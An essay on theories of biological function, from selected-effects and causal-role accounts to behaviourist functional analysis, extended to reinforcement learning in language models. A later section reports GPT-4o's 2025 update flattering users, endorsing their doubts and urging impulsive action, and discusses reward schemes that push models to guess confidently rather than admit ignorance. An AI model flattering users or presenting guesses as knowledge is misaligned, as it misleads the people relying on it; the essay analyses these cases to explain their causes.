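Most regulation would fail Garson's test, since different levels of blood sugar, for example, are not a population competing for anything. Defenders of the view reply that selection doesn't require competition. An exam can select the winner of an award even if there is only one candidate, because that candidate might have failed.

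The analogy is weaker than it looks because the examiners have decided beforehand what deserves the award, so their intentions supply the standard. Without those intentions, we have only a mechanism that lets some things continue and stops others, and a sieve does that. A sieve isn't part of a living body that maintains itself. But if this is what makes the difference, then the body's organisation explains much of what selection was supposed to explain.

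A regulator sets a standard for the parts it controls, but not for its own behaviour. A regulator such as the pancreas would therefore have a function only if another mechanism regulated it or natural selection had favoured it. Bodies do contain regulators of regulators, but the series has to end with one that no further mechanism regulates.

In the table, "competition" means an explicit requirement that the variants affect one another's chances, and "derived" refers to Millikan's derived functions.

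| Theory | Copying | Variants | Competition | Recency | Processes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Required | Required | Not explicit | Not required | Evolution, trial and error; neural selection and regulation only as derived |
| Neander | Required | Required | Not explicit | Since selection pressures last changed (later version) | Evolution |
| Godfrey-Smith | Required | Required | Not explicit | Required | Evolution, trial and error |
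| Garson | Not required | Required | Competition or cooperation over a shared resource | Inherited from the traditional theory | Evolution, trial and error, neural selection |
| Regulation as selection | Not required | Not required | Not required | Selection is still going on | Evolution, trial and error, neural selection, regulation |

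## Can something have a function without a history of selection?

A physiologist can find out what a heart does without knowing how it evolved, as William Harvey did. Several philosophers conclude that a part has its function because of what it does, or could do, now. On their view, natural selection may explain how hearts came to pump, but hearts would have the same function without that history.

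### What a part contributes to its system

Cummins thinks that a thing's function explains how a larger system manages to do something. Philosophers call functions of this kind causal-role functions. Earlier philosophers, he thinks, wrongly assumed that a function must explain why the thing is there. He imagines an ancient building that collapsed, leaving a fragment of stone embedded in a mosaic. The local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so the stone has the function of showing the time, but it isn't there because it casts a shadow.

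To find the heart's function, we analyse what the circulatory system can do:

1. Choose a capacity to explain. The system can carry oxygen, food and waste around the body.
2. Divide it into simpler capacities. *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* lists pumping, directing the flow and diffusing materials.
3. Find the parts that have these capacities. The heart can pump, valves can stop blood from flowing backwards, and oxygen and waste can pass through the thin walls of the capillaries.
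4. Show how the parts work together. The heart pushes blood through the arteries to the capillaries, where the exchange takes place, and the veins return the blood to the heart.
5. Read off the function. This explanation relies on the heart's ability to pump, so pumping is the heart's function relative to this analysis.

We can then analyse pumping in the same way, into the contraction of muscle and the closing of valves, and continue until general laws of physics and chemistry explain the rest. In Cummins's general formula, *x* has the function of φ-ing in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of how *s* can ψ, if *x* can φ in *s* and the analysis correctly explains *s*'s ability to ψ partly by *x*'s ability to φ.

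Survival isn't part of the formula, and Cummins regards this as an advantage. If pigeons had plenty of food and no predators, flying might merely waste their energy. Biologists would still say that the function of the wings was to let pigeons fly, and want to know how the wings did it.

However, the formula seems to give functions to too many things. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and the heartbeat explains why the combined noise throbs, so making it throb would be a function of the heart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. Cummins replies that an analysis is more worthwhile the more the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind from it, and the more complicated the organisation needed to produce it. Explaining a machine's ability to solve logic problems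 by its ability to store ones and zeros does well by all three criteria, whereas explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly. He admits that this makes functions a matter of degree, which he says "may be philosophically disappointing" but can't be avoided.

Malfunction is a more serious problem. On Cummins's formula, a part has a function only if the part can perform it. A heart too malformed to pump therefore doesn't have the function of pumping, and so can't be failing at it. Such a heart is unusual, because most hearts pump, but a part can be unusual without failing at anything.

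Cummins also denies that natural selection links what an organ does to why it is there. Many single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a sac that expels the water that seeps in. Some marine species have one too, although they have the opposite problem. Cummins infers that the vacuole is there for the same reason in both groups, and so not because of what it does. An organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and mutations alter genes whether or not the change is useful. Selection can only remove some of the resulting organisms.

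This argument doesn't account for how complex organs evolve. An eye takes many mutations, and if selection has made animals with the earlier ones common, a later one is much more likely to occur in an animal that already has them. Selection therefore affects which organs mutation can produce, even though it doesn't direct any single mutation. The marine vacuole could also be a leftover from freshwater ancestors, in which case expelling water would help to explain its presence in both the ancestors and their marine descendants.

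### Goals and chances of survival

Some philosophers agree that a part's function depends on what it contributes now, but restrict what it must contribute to. Tugby, in *Teleology*, defends the view that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of its system. On this view, the function of the metal strip in a thermostat is to gauge temperature, because this helps the thermostat keep a room at the set temperature. The dirt in the pipe has no function, because the pipe has no goal.

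This makes the answer depend on what counts as a goal. One proposal is that a system's goal is a state to which it returns after a disturbance, but by that definition a marble in a bowl has a goal. Tugby accepts that even the water cycle might be goal-directed. Nahas requires the goal to belong to an agent, which excludes the marble but requires an account of what an agent is.

Cummins asks why survival, for example, should be the goal that matters. If surviving is itself a function of the organism, we need a larger system to give the organism that function. If it isn't, the theorist has picked out survival without saying why contributions to it are functions. Survival also can't be the only goal, since the sex organs of some salmon have a function even though using them kills the fish.

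Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, define a biological function by a propensity, or standing tendency, rather than by a goal. A trait has a function when it gives the creature a greater propensity to survive in its natural habitat. A bee's sting has a function even though most bees never sting, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. For an organ, the habitat includes the rest of a healthy body, so a patient's heart keeps its function even when other organs have failed and its pumping can no longer save him.

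Bigelow and Pargetter's main argument concerns new traits. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a warmer coat. On a selected-effects theory, the coat has no function until selection has favoured it, so we can't say that it spread because it had a function. Bigelow and Pargetter can say this, because on their theory the coat has a function from the start. This is a small advantage, since a selected-effects theorist can still say that the coat spread because it kept animals warm.

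Heart sounds are a problem for Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, as they are for Wright's. The thud improves a patient's chances by alerting doctors, so their theory gives it that function. Bigelow and Pargetter agree that this sounds wrong and suggest excluding effects that would occur anyway as by-products of something else, but they don't work out how. Their theory also has difficulty explaining what is wrong with a heart that can't pump, because such a heart gives its owner no propensity to survive. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) objects that they don't address the explanatory problem that philosophers developed historical theories to solve.

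### Parts that maintain what maintains them

A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat vaporises the wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, argue that organisms also maintain the conditions for their own existence, but do so through parts with different jobs. On their organizational theory, a trait has a function when:

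1. it helps to maintain the organisation of a system;
2. that organisation produces and maintains the trait; and
3. the system produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, the body builds and maintains it, and the body also has other organs, such as lungs and kidneys. The flame fails the third condition because it has no comparable set of different parts. The oxygen that an animal breathes fails the second because the animal's body doesn't make it, so it is useful but has no function.

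Unlike the other non-historical theories, this one explains why a heart has lasted. My heart exists today partly because it pumped yesterday, so even a single heart can satisfy Wright's clauses. But the theory doesn't explain why an embryo grew a heart.

To allow for malfunction, Mossio and colleagues compare a system with others of its class. People can live without sight, but a sighted person's way of finding food and moving around depends on working eyes. If the eyes fail, the person has to organise these activities differently. It is hard, though, to say which class a system belongs to. Mossio and colleagues define classes by shared organisation, but a baby whose heart has never pumped doesn't fully share the usual human organisation. If we count the baby as human because its parents were, our classification depends on history.

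On this theory, lucky effects can also count as functions. The primary function of noses is to warm and moisten air, but they can have the secondary function of holding up spectacles. Even the heart's thud may have a secondary function if it helps doctors keep the patient alive.

Mossio and colleagues concede that reproductive organs don't help maintain the individual that has them. If one treated parents and offspring as parts of a single, longer-lasting system, an organ would have its function because it helps produce later organisms with the same organ, which is close to what historical theories already require.

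### Swampman

The best-known objection to historical theories comes from a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson used the story to make a point about thought and meaning. He argued that the copy can't *recognise* anyone, because it has never met anyone.

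Swampman's heart pumps exactly as Davidson's did, but it has no ancestors and nobody designed it, so on a selected-effects theory it has no function. Bigelow and Pargetter raise the same objection with a whole world that came into existence by chance five minutes ago and is otherwise just like ours. They find it hard to believe that nothing in that world has a function, as the historical theories imply.

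Millikan accepts that an accidental double's organs have no proper functions. She had described such a double in her 1984 book, before Davidson's Swampman story. She can reply, as she did about Harvey, that her definition is a theoretical one, and that a liquid that merely looked and tasted like water would not refute the chemical definition of water. She later added that the sciences group things whose similarity has an explanation. Humans resemble one another because of common descent, but Swampman resembles them by accident.

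Neander replied with the example of Swampcow, a chance duplicate of a cow. If biologists classify animals by descent, it isn't a cow, even though it looks like one. Our impression that its organs have functions may be as unreliable as our impression that it is a cow.

These replies show that the result is consistent, but they won't persuade anyone who cares more about what Swampman's heart is doing than about how to classify him. A different version of the story helps the historical side more. If the lightning had made a man with a lump of muscle in his chest that couldn't pump, it would be hard to say whether he had a defective heart or just a lump. We seem tempted to call it defective because we compare it with our own hearts, which have a history of selection.

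### Are functions causes?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that selection isn't what gives traits their functions. A heart's red colour is inherited as reliably as its ability to pump, so a theory that gives every inherited trait a function gives one to the colour too. They concede that this objection applies only to "bare" versions of the selection theory, which don't require selection *for* an effect. Stronger versions already exclude the colour, because selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for being red.

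Their more general objection is that natural selection passively filters traits and does no physical work. Organisms spend the energy needed to stay alive and to produce more offspring than will survive, and without this surplus, there would be nothing to select from. A trait must also help an animal before selection can favour it, so selection presupposes functions and can't create them. If we explain the function of today's hearts by that of earlier hearts, we then have to explain the earlier function, which leads to a regress.

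A selected-effects theorist can accept most of this. A sieve does no work either, but it explains why the flour has no lumps. Similarly, muscle supplies the energy for pumping, and selection explains why animals with such muscles are common. The regress stops because the earliest useful pumping didn't have to be a function. It was an effect that helped some animals reproduce, and pumping became a function once selection had favoured hearts for it. This effect was also a cause of later hearts, so "causes, not effects" is a false choice. The drawback, as Bigelow and Pargetter point out, is that the first useful heart had no function.

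García-Valdecasas and Deacon also repeat the common complaint that we can't learn what an organ contributes now from a function fixed by the past. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, replies that physiologists can use selected functions in explaining how bodies work, even if those functions don't themselves cause anything. For instance, knowing what each organ is supposed to do may help a physiologist trace a patient's symptoms to the failing organ.

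García-Valdecasas and Deacon instead identify a function with the work a part does, moment by moment, against the body's tendency to decay. They compare this to a projectile's velocity at an instant, which is real even though the projectile covers no distance in that instant. A mammal's heat production, for example, can be measured against the heat it loses through its skin. It's less clear how their account would apply to a skull, which protects the brain while doing hardly any work, or to a stopped heart, which does none.

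### Three tests

The theories differ in whether they explain why a part is there, allow it to malfunction, and exclude effects that are merely lucky.

| Theory | Explains why the part is there? | Allows malfunction? | Excludes lucky effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Yes, by what earlier instances did | Yes | Yes, unless selection comes to favour them |
| Causal role | No, and isn't meant to | Only with an added standard | No |
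| Goal contribution | Not by itself | Only with an added standard | Not if they serve the goal |
| Propensity | Only why it persists or spreads | Mainly when the fault lies elsewhere in the body | Flukes, but not reliable by-products |
| Organizational | Why it lasts, not why it first formed | Yes, compared with others of its class | No; they can be secondary functions |
| Work against decay | Partly, since the work keeps the body going | Not worked out | Not worked out |

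Selected-effects theories do best, but the choice of tests favours them. Tugby also asks that a theory roughly match how scientists and other people use the word "function". By that test, a theory on which Swampman's heart and useful new traits have no function does worse than its rivals.

### One concept or two?

Pluralists think the theories answer different questions. A causal-role function answers "What does it do here?", and a selected effect answers "Why is it here?" Millikan treats both proper functions and what she calls "Cummins functions" as apparently useful in biology. The answers can differ. The cave fish's cyst is there partly because its ancestors' eyes could see, but it contributes nothing to sight now. Swampman's heart contributes to his circulation, but selection didn't put it there. Answering the two questions also requires different evidence. Stopping a heart can show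 what it contributes to the body, but not whether selection favoured earlier hearts for that contribution.

Philip Kitcher and Denis Walsh, among others, think that a single concept of function covers both cases. Mossio and colleagues also want one theory, because they think the heart's pumping both sustains the body and explains why the heart is still there. This works for the heart's persistence, but why vertebrates have hearts at all is a separate question.

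Neander's objection is harder to answer. She argues that physiologists use both minimal and proper functions to explain how bodies and brains work, and that neither notion is the one Cummins defined. A textbook diagram of the circulation, for example, shows a healthy heart, not an average of healthy and diseased ones. If she is right, the answer to "What does it do here?" often includes a standard for what the part is supposed to do, and pluralists can't neatly assign each question its own concept of function.

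Identifying functions by asking "Why is it here?" also causes problems. Buller describes segregation distorter genes, which disable sperm that carry the other version of the gene. In a male with one copy, such a gene ends up in 95 to 99% of the working sperm. A male with two copies is sterile or dies before he can reproduce. Disrupting sperm explains why the gene is still around, yet biologists don't call this its function. A pluralist could reply that it is a function of the gene, but not one that serves the animal. Alternatively, a pluralist could require a selected effect to benefit the whole organism. This would match biologists' usage better, but being a selected effect would then no longer be enough to count as a function.

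## Can a history of reinforcement show what a behaviour is for?

Learned behaviour has a much shorter history than the heart, which selection spread among vertebrates when nobody was keeping a record. If a rat presses a lever because pressing has brought it food, every press and pellet falls within the rat's lifetime, and a psychologist could have recorded them all. Behaviourists, who explain behaviour by its circumstances and consequences rather than by thoughts or wishes, think such a record is all we need to explain the pressing. They also have a method for finding out what keeps a behaviour going when nobody has kept a record.

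### The law of effect

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a catch. A cat would scratch and push at everything until it opened the door by accident. Over repeated trials the useless movements became rarer and the cat got out sooner. Thorndike called the principle behind this the law of effect. Wechsler, Shearer and Erk (2025), in *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning*, summarise it: good outcomes reinforce a behaviour and make the animal likely to repeat it. They also give a simple formula that makes the idea exact:

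p(i) = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here p(i) is the probability that the animal will choose behaviour i next from n possible behaviours, and cᵢ is a starting value plus everything that behaviour i has earned so far. Suppose a rat can run, jump or press a lever, and each behaviour starts at 1, so each has a probability of one third. If only pressing earns food, worth 1 each time, the probability of pressing rises to 2/4 after one rewarded press, 3/5 after two and 4/6 after three. Learning starts fast and then slows, as it does in real animals. The formula has no term for what the rat wants or expects. Under this formula, the rat also can't learn a behaviour that starts at 0, because that behaviour never occurs and so never earns anything.

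B. F. Skinner paid more attention to the circumstances. If pressing brings food only while a light is on, the rat comes to press mostly when the light is on. A full description therefore has three terms: the circumstance, the behaviour and the consequence. "Selection by Consequences" (1981) argued that natural selection, conditioning and the evolution of cultures all explain things by what earlier instances led to. Skinner thought that a record of past consequences could replace talk of purpose. In his view, the rat presses because food followed its earlier presses, not in order to get food.

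On this view, a woman crosses the road because earlier crossings got her to the other side. This explanation avoids the time-order problem without mentioning desires or beliefs. But suppose she is in an unfamiliar town and crosses because someone has just told her that the pavement ahead is closed. A behaviourist can say that heeding such warnings has helped her before. This may be true, but it is a guess about her past, and it would be easier to ask her what she believes.

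### Why people hurt themselves

The method for cases without a record, which behaviourists call functional analysis, comes from clinical work with people who hit or bite themselves. In *Toward a functional analysis of self-injury* (1994, first published in 1982), Iwata, Dorsey and colleagues observed nine people with developmental disabilities in short, repeated sessions of four kinds.

| Session | What followed self-injury | What a high rate would suggest |
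|---|---|---|
| Attention | An adult showed concern | Attention maintains it |
| Demand | The adult briefly stopped setting tasks | Escape from tasks maintains it |
| Alone | Nothing, as there was no adult and there were no toys | Its own sensations maintain it |
| Play | Nothing; there were toys, and the adult gave attention when there was no self-injury | (For comparison) |

In six of the nine participants, self-injury was consistently more frequent in one kind of session than in the others, though the kind varied among them. Later clinicians carried out such analyses with 152 people. Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations maintained the behaviour in 58 of them, attention or access to things such as food in 40, and the sensations it produced in 39. More than one kind of consequence maintained it in eight people, and the results for the other seven were too irregular to interpret.

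So two boys may bang their heads in the same way for different reasons, and the right treatment depends on the reason. Sending a boy out of the lesson may help if attention maintains the banging, because it deprives him of attention, but it rewards the banging if escape from the lesson maintains it.

A functional analysis is indirect evidence about the past. It shows that attention can keep the behaviour going now, and the clinician infers that attention also kept it going before. This inference is usually reasonable, though a participant could in principle have learned the connection during the sessions. The conclusion that sensations maintain a behaviour is weaker because it rests on elimination. If someone hits himself most when alone, other people's reactions can't be the reinforcer, so the clinician infers that the sensation is.

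If attention does maintain the banging, the behaviour satisfies Wright's clauses, even if the boy never planned it. On some selected-effects theories, including Millikan's and Garson's, its function is then to get attention.

### The same law as a training rule

Skinner's article allowed that selection by consequences might also occur in machines made by living things. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

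The simplest rule for making this adjustment is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992:

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

- x is the prompt, and y is the output that the network produced.
- θ stands for the network's weights. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old weights.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the network, with its present weights, produces y in response to x.
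- ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to shift the weights so that y becomes more probable.
- r is the reward for y, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward.
- α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

If an output's reward is above average, r − b is positive and the weights shift to make that output more probable; if it is below average, they shift the other way. Newer methods elaborate on this. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one in which the network writes a group of responses to the same prompt. The baseline is the group's average reward, and the method divides each reward's difference from that baseline by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

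REINFORCE has all three of Skinner's terms, with x as the circumstance, y as the behaviour and r as the consequence. But programmers build the law of effect into REINFORCE, whereas Thorndike had to discover it by watching animals, and it could have turned out to be false. The guarantee covers only one small step, for one output to one prompt. Later steps may undo the change, and only testing can show how it affects the network's answers to other prompts. The reward enters the calculation after the output is finished, so the rule works whether or not the network represents or wants the reward.

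### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's account supports part of the obvious explanation, that users gave a thumbs-up to responses that agreed with them and that rewarding the model for these ratings made agreement more frequent. The update did add a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI acknowledges that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. Its early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

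*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, which was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. His opinion is informed, but we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

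Nor does the withdrawal, because it reversed all the changes at once. If a boy stops banging his head after his parents take him home from a clinic, we can't tell whether he has left behind the attention, the tasks or the noise. To isolate the ratings, OpenAI could train several copies of the earlier model from the same starting point:

- One copy would get every change in the update.
- One would get every change except the ratings.
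- One would get the ratings after someone had shuffled them among the responses, so that a thumbs-up no longer depended on what a response said.

The researchers would then count how often each copy endorsed a false claim or a bad plan in reply to a fixed set of prompts. Shuffling the ratings for one copy would leave its total number of thumbs-up unchanged, but flattery would no longer receive more of them than other responses. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The ratings probably reinforced flattery, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

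The night before the withdrawal, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. This changed the circumstances in which the model responded but not its weights. A new instruction can therefore suppress a behaviour without showing what had reinforced it.

### Guessing when a blank earns nothing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing like this because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0, so even a random date, with about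 a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

REINFORCE shows what such grading would do if a company used it as the reward in training. Suppose that a single weight determines how often the network guesses, and that it now guesses with probability g and otherwise abstains. Averaged over many attempts, the rule pushes that weight towards guessing by an amount proportional to:

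g(1 − g) × (average reward for guessing − reward for abstaining)

The baseline b cancels out. Under right-or-wrong grading, the bracket equals p, which is positive however poor the guess, so guessing becomes more frequent. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. The bracket then becomes (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only if p exceeds t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and training favours a guess only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

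The push also depends on the factor g(1 − g). If the network never abstains, g is 1 and the push is zero, however large the reward for abstaining, so the network, like the rat, can't learn from a consequence that never occurs.

This is a good argument about incentives, but it isn't evidence about the history of any particular model. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The paper finds that nine of the ten popular tests it examines give no credit for "I don't know", but a test run after training doesn't change any weights. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that tests encourage guessing but do not directly cause the false answers. They can cause them indirectly, since developers choose training methods that raise the scores. To show that reward reinforced guessing in a given model, we would have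 to know how its trainers scored abstentions.

Some false answers have no history of reward. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that errors would arise at this stage even if the text contained none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A wrong birthday may therefore come from a model that nobody has rewarded or from one whose rewards favoured guessing, and, as with the two boys, the act looks the same in both cases.

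### Experiments that change the reward

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as they study other things that behave, by observing them, changing their surroundings and interpreting the results. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and one by threats. A score for the outcome would not distinguish them. Cherep and colleagues propose a research programme more than they report findings. They fault behaviourism for looking only at inputs and outputs, and they welcome evidence about what happens inside a system.

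Careful observation alone can't reveal what a behaviour is for. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) sorts models by how they go about their tasks. "Planful" models state what they will do next at almost every step. Like "head-banging", the label describes the form of the behaviour. A model might state its plans because doing so led to higher rewards, or because it learned from text in which people stated theirs.

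Wei and colleagues come much closer to a functional analysis, although their aim was to make models more truthful and they don't use the term. They trained the same language models on the same questions with two different rewards. The binary reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The ternary reward differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know". The table gives results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a set of factual questions for which it could consult retrieved documents. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers.

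| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention because the training rule compares each response's score with its group's average. If any response in a group is right, an abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely. If none is right, every response scores −1 and nothing changes. The binary reward can therefore never make abstention more likely. Under the ternary reward, an abstention scores above the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones.

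This is strong evidence that the reward for "I don't know" controlled how often the model abstained. A second model, from the Qwen family, showed the same pattern. But on the hardest set of questions, which require several steps of reasoning, the share Llama answered correctly fell from 26.1% under the binary reward to 15.0% under the ternary one.

Wei and colleagues also had an advantage over Iwata. They could start both kinds of training from the same weights, whereas a clinician can't copy a patient and raise the two copies differently. Their result shows that a reward can produce guessing, but not that the same reward produced it in a commercial model with a different, unpublished history. To show that, someone would have to repeat the commercial model's own training with the reward changed.

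Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to separate the effects of the consequence from those of the circumstance. Their prompts stated how confident the model should be before answering. In one version of the training, the penalty for a mistake increased with the required confidence. In another, the prompts were the same but the penalty was fixed. If the model learns to follow the prompt because doing so increases its reward, the first version should teach this better. The results were inconclusive. They are weak evidence against the idea, because there were only three training runs of each version, each using 504 questions.

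Another part of the study kept the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide whether to show each answer. On questions like those in its training, the selector let through 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter, and the share of errors among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. A user who sees "I don't know" can't tell whether the answering model has learned to abstain or a selector has withheld its answer.

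### When the history is only presumed

In his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner tried to explain human speech by reinforcement. According to King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, Noam Chomsky's famous, hostile review of 1959 posed a dilemma. If Skinner used words like "reinforcement" in the strict sense they have in experiments with rats and pigeons, his claims about speech were false. If he used them loosely, his claims explained no more than everyday talk of what people want. For example, saying that a poet writes because writing is reinforcing only means that the poet likes to write, unless we can point to consequences of the poet's earlier writing that made the poet write more often.

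Skinner never replied, but Kenneth MacCorquodale did in 1970, arguing that the book offered a hypothesis, not a finished result. King adds that researchers have since run hundreds of experiments on human speech using Skinner's categories. These experiments answer the complaint that all the evidence came from animals. They show that consequences can shape what people say, but they don't supply the history of reinforcement behind an ordinary remark, which nobody recorded.

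For trained neural networks, there is a good answer to Chomsky, because their history can be recorded rather than presumed. During reinforcement learning, a company can log every prompt, output, reward and change to the weights. The engineers' program also computes the reward as a definite number, so nobody has to infer that an output was rewarding from the fact that it became more frequent.

But it helps only people who have the logs. Most people who say that a chatbot flatters its users "because it was rewarded for it" have not seen any logs, and Chomsky's objection applies fully to them. Even a complete log records only which rewards followed which outputs. To find out whether the flattery would have appeared anyway, someone still has to train a copy without the reward.

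### Untrained situations and fixed weights

A model receives many prompts that its training did not include, such as a request for the birthday of someone who became famous last week. Training never rewarded an answer to that question. We can say that the model guesses because guessing was rewarded on similar questions, but then we need to know which questions count as similar for the model, and the log doesn't contain that information. Terven and colleagues trained and tuned their selector on one collection of trivia questions and tested it on another. It beat the simpler filter there too, but scored worse than a system that never answered. A system may therefore learn when to abstain only for questions much like the ones it trained on.

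The method is also more limited for deployed models than for rats, because a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed. A rat gradually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. If a user complains about a model's guess, the complaint may affect the rest of that conversation, because the model reads it as part of the text, but the model will guess just as readily for the next user.

Iwata's design, in which the experimenter changes what follows a behaviour and watches its frequency, doesn't work on a model whose weights are fixed. An experimenter can use the prompt to announce a penalty for mistakes, and the model may abstain more often as a result. But the announcement is part of the circumstances in which the model answers, and no penalty changes the weights. If the evidence supports it, we can say that ratings *reinforced* such a model's flattery during training, but not that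 they maintain it now. If the company later uses complaints about the model to train a new version, they become consequences for that version and not for the one that prompted them.

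## Is training a selection process that creates functions?

Flattery is a behavior of a whole network, whereas the part of a network that responds to pointed ears is more like an organ. To find out what that part is for, we have to look at how training changed its weights. Philosophers who use functions to explain what thoughts are about usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or "some other similar process" selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. It is disputed whether training is similar enough to natural selection.

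Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a selection process that creates functions. They ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and on some theories a state can do so only if it has the right function. Training, they say, is more likely to preserve arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error, just as natural selection is more likely to preserve traits that help animals reproduce. They conclude that the function of an arrangement is its role in minimising the loss.

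They note that mutations are random while training moves the weights towards lower loss, but they consider this difference irrelevant because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They are right that directed change is no obstacle in itself, since none of the main theories of function requires variation to be random. But a selected-effects theory requires more than a goal, because the weights must also have the right kind of history.

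"Minimising the loss" is also too general to be the function of any one part. Every useful organ helps an animal leave offspring, but we say the heart is for pumping because that is how it helps. In the same way, a part of a network might be for detecting ears if detecting ears is how it lowered the loss.

### Other sources of purpose

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, consider other possible sources of a network's purpose. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that turns an applicant's finances and social media history into a credit score. Its programmers train it on millions of past cases until its scores are close to those of human assessors. Trained on different data, the same starting network could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

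Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of a network's functions: the intentions of its designers, the network's own survival (or whatever corresponds to survival for a network), and the goals of the people and the network as one system. They don't choose between them, but they suggest preferring the one that would help interpreters learn most.

The designers' intentions explain why the bank has SmartCredit, but nobody planned what a particular neuron inside it would do. Their intentions can also conflict with the training objective. The bank wanted to know who would repay, but the loss measured agreement with the old assessors. If those assessors had unfairly marked down people from certain streets, weights that reproduced this bias would have lowered the loss.

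The idea of survival applies awkwardly to training, because a network that scores badly is adjusted rather than eliminated. Something like survival does occur among whole models when a company keeps one in service and withdraws another, as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. But the company keeps or withdraws all of a model's parts together, so we learn little about any one part from that choice.

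The joint system gives SmartCredit a role in the bank's lending. That role is close to a causal-role function, and it doesn't explain how the weights came to have their values. For the parts of a network, training is the only candidate for that explanation.

### One step with two weights

Consider a tiny network that scores photographs for how likely they are to show a cat, where 1 means a cat and 0 means no cat. It has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the animal has pointed ears and 0 otherwise, and the second, x₂, is 1 if it wears a collar and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

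score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The loss is the squared error, (score − y)², where y is the correct answer. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Here the gradient is 2(score − y) times the weight's input. The algorithm then multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, which we can set at 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight.

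Suppose the weights start at 0.2 and 0.5, and the first photograph shows a cat with pointed ears and no collar. Then x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and y is 1.

| | Ear weight | Collar weight | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | −1.6 | 0 | | |
| After the step | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The ear weight rose because raising it would lower the loss. If the photograph had cropped out the cat's ears, x₁ would have been 0, so the ear weight would have had no effect on the loss and would have stayed at 0.2. If the label had been "not a cat", the gradient would have been +0.4 and the weight would have fallen to 0.16. So whether the weight changed, and in which direction, depended on its effect on the loss.

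If we repeat the step with the same photograph, the ear weight approaches 1, and the changes get smaller as the error shrinks. The weight then tends to stay there, because if something lowered it to 0.9, the loss would rise and the next steps would raise the weight again.

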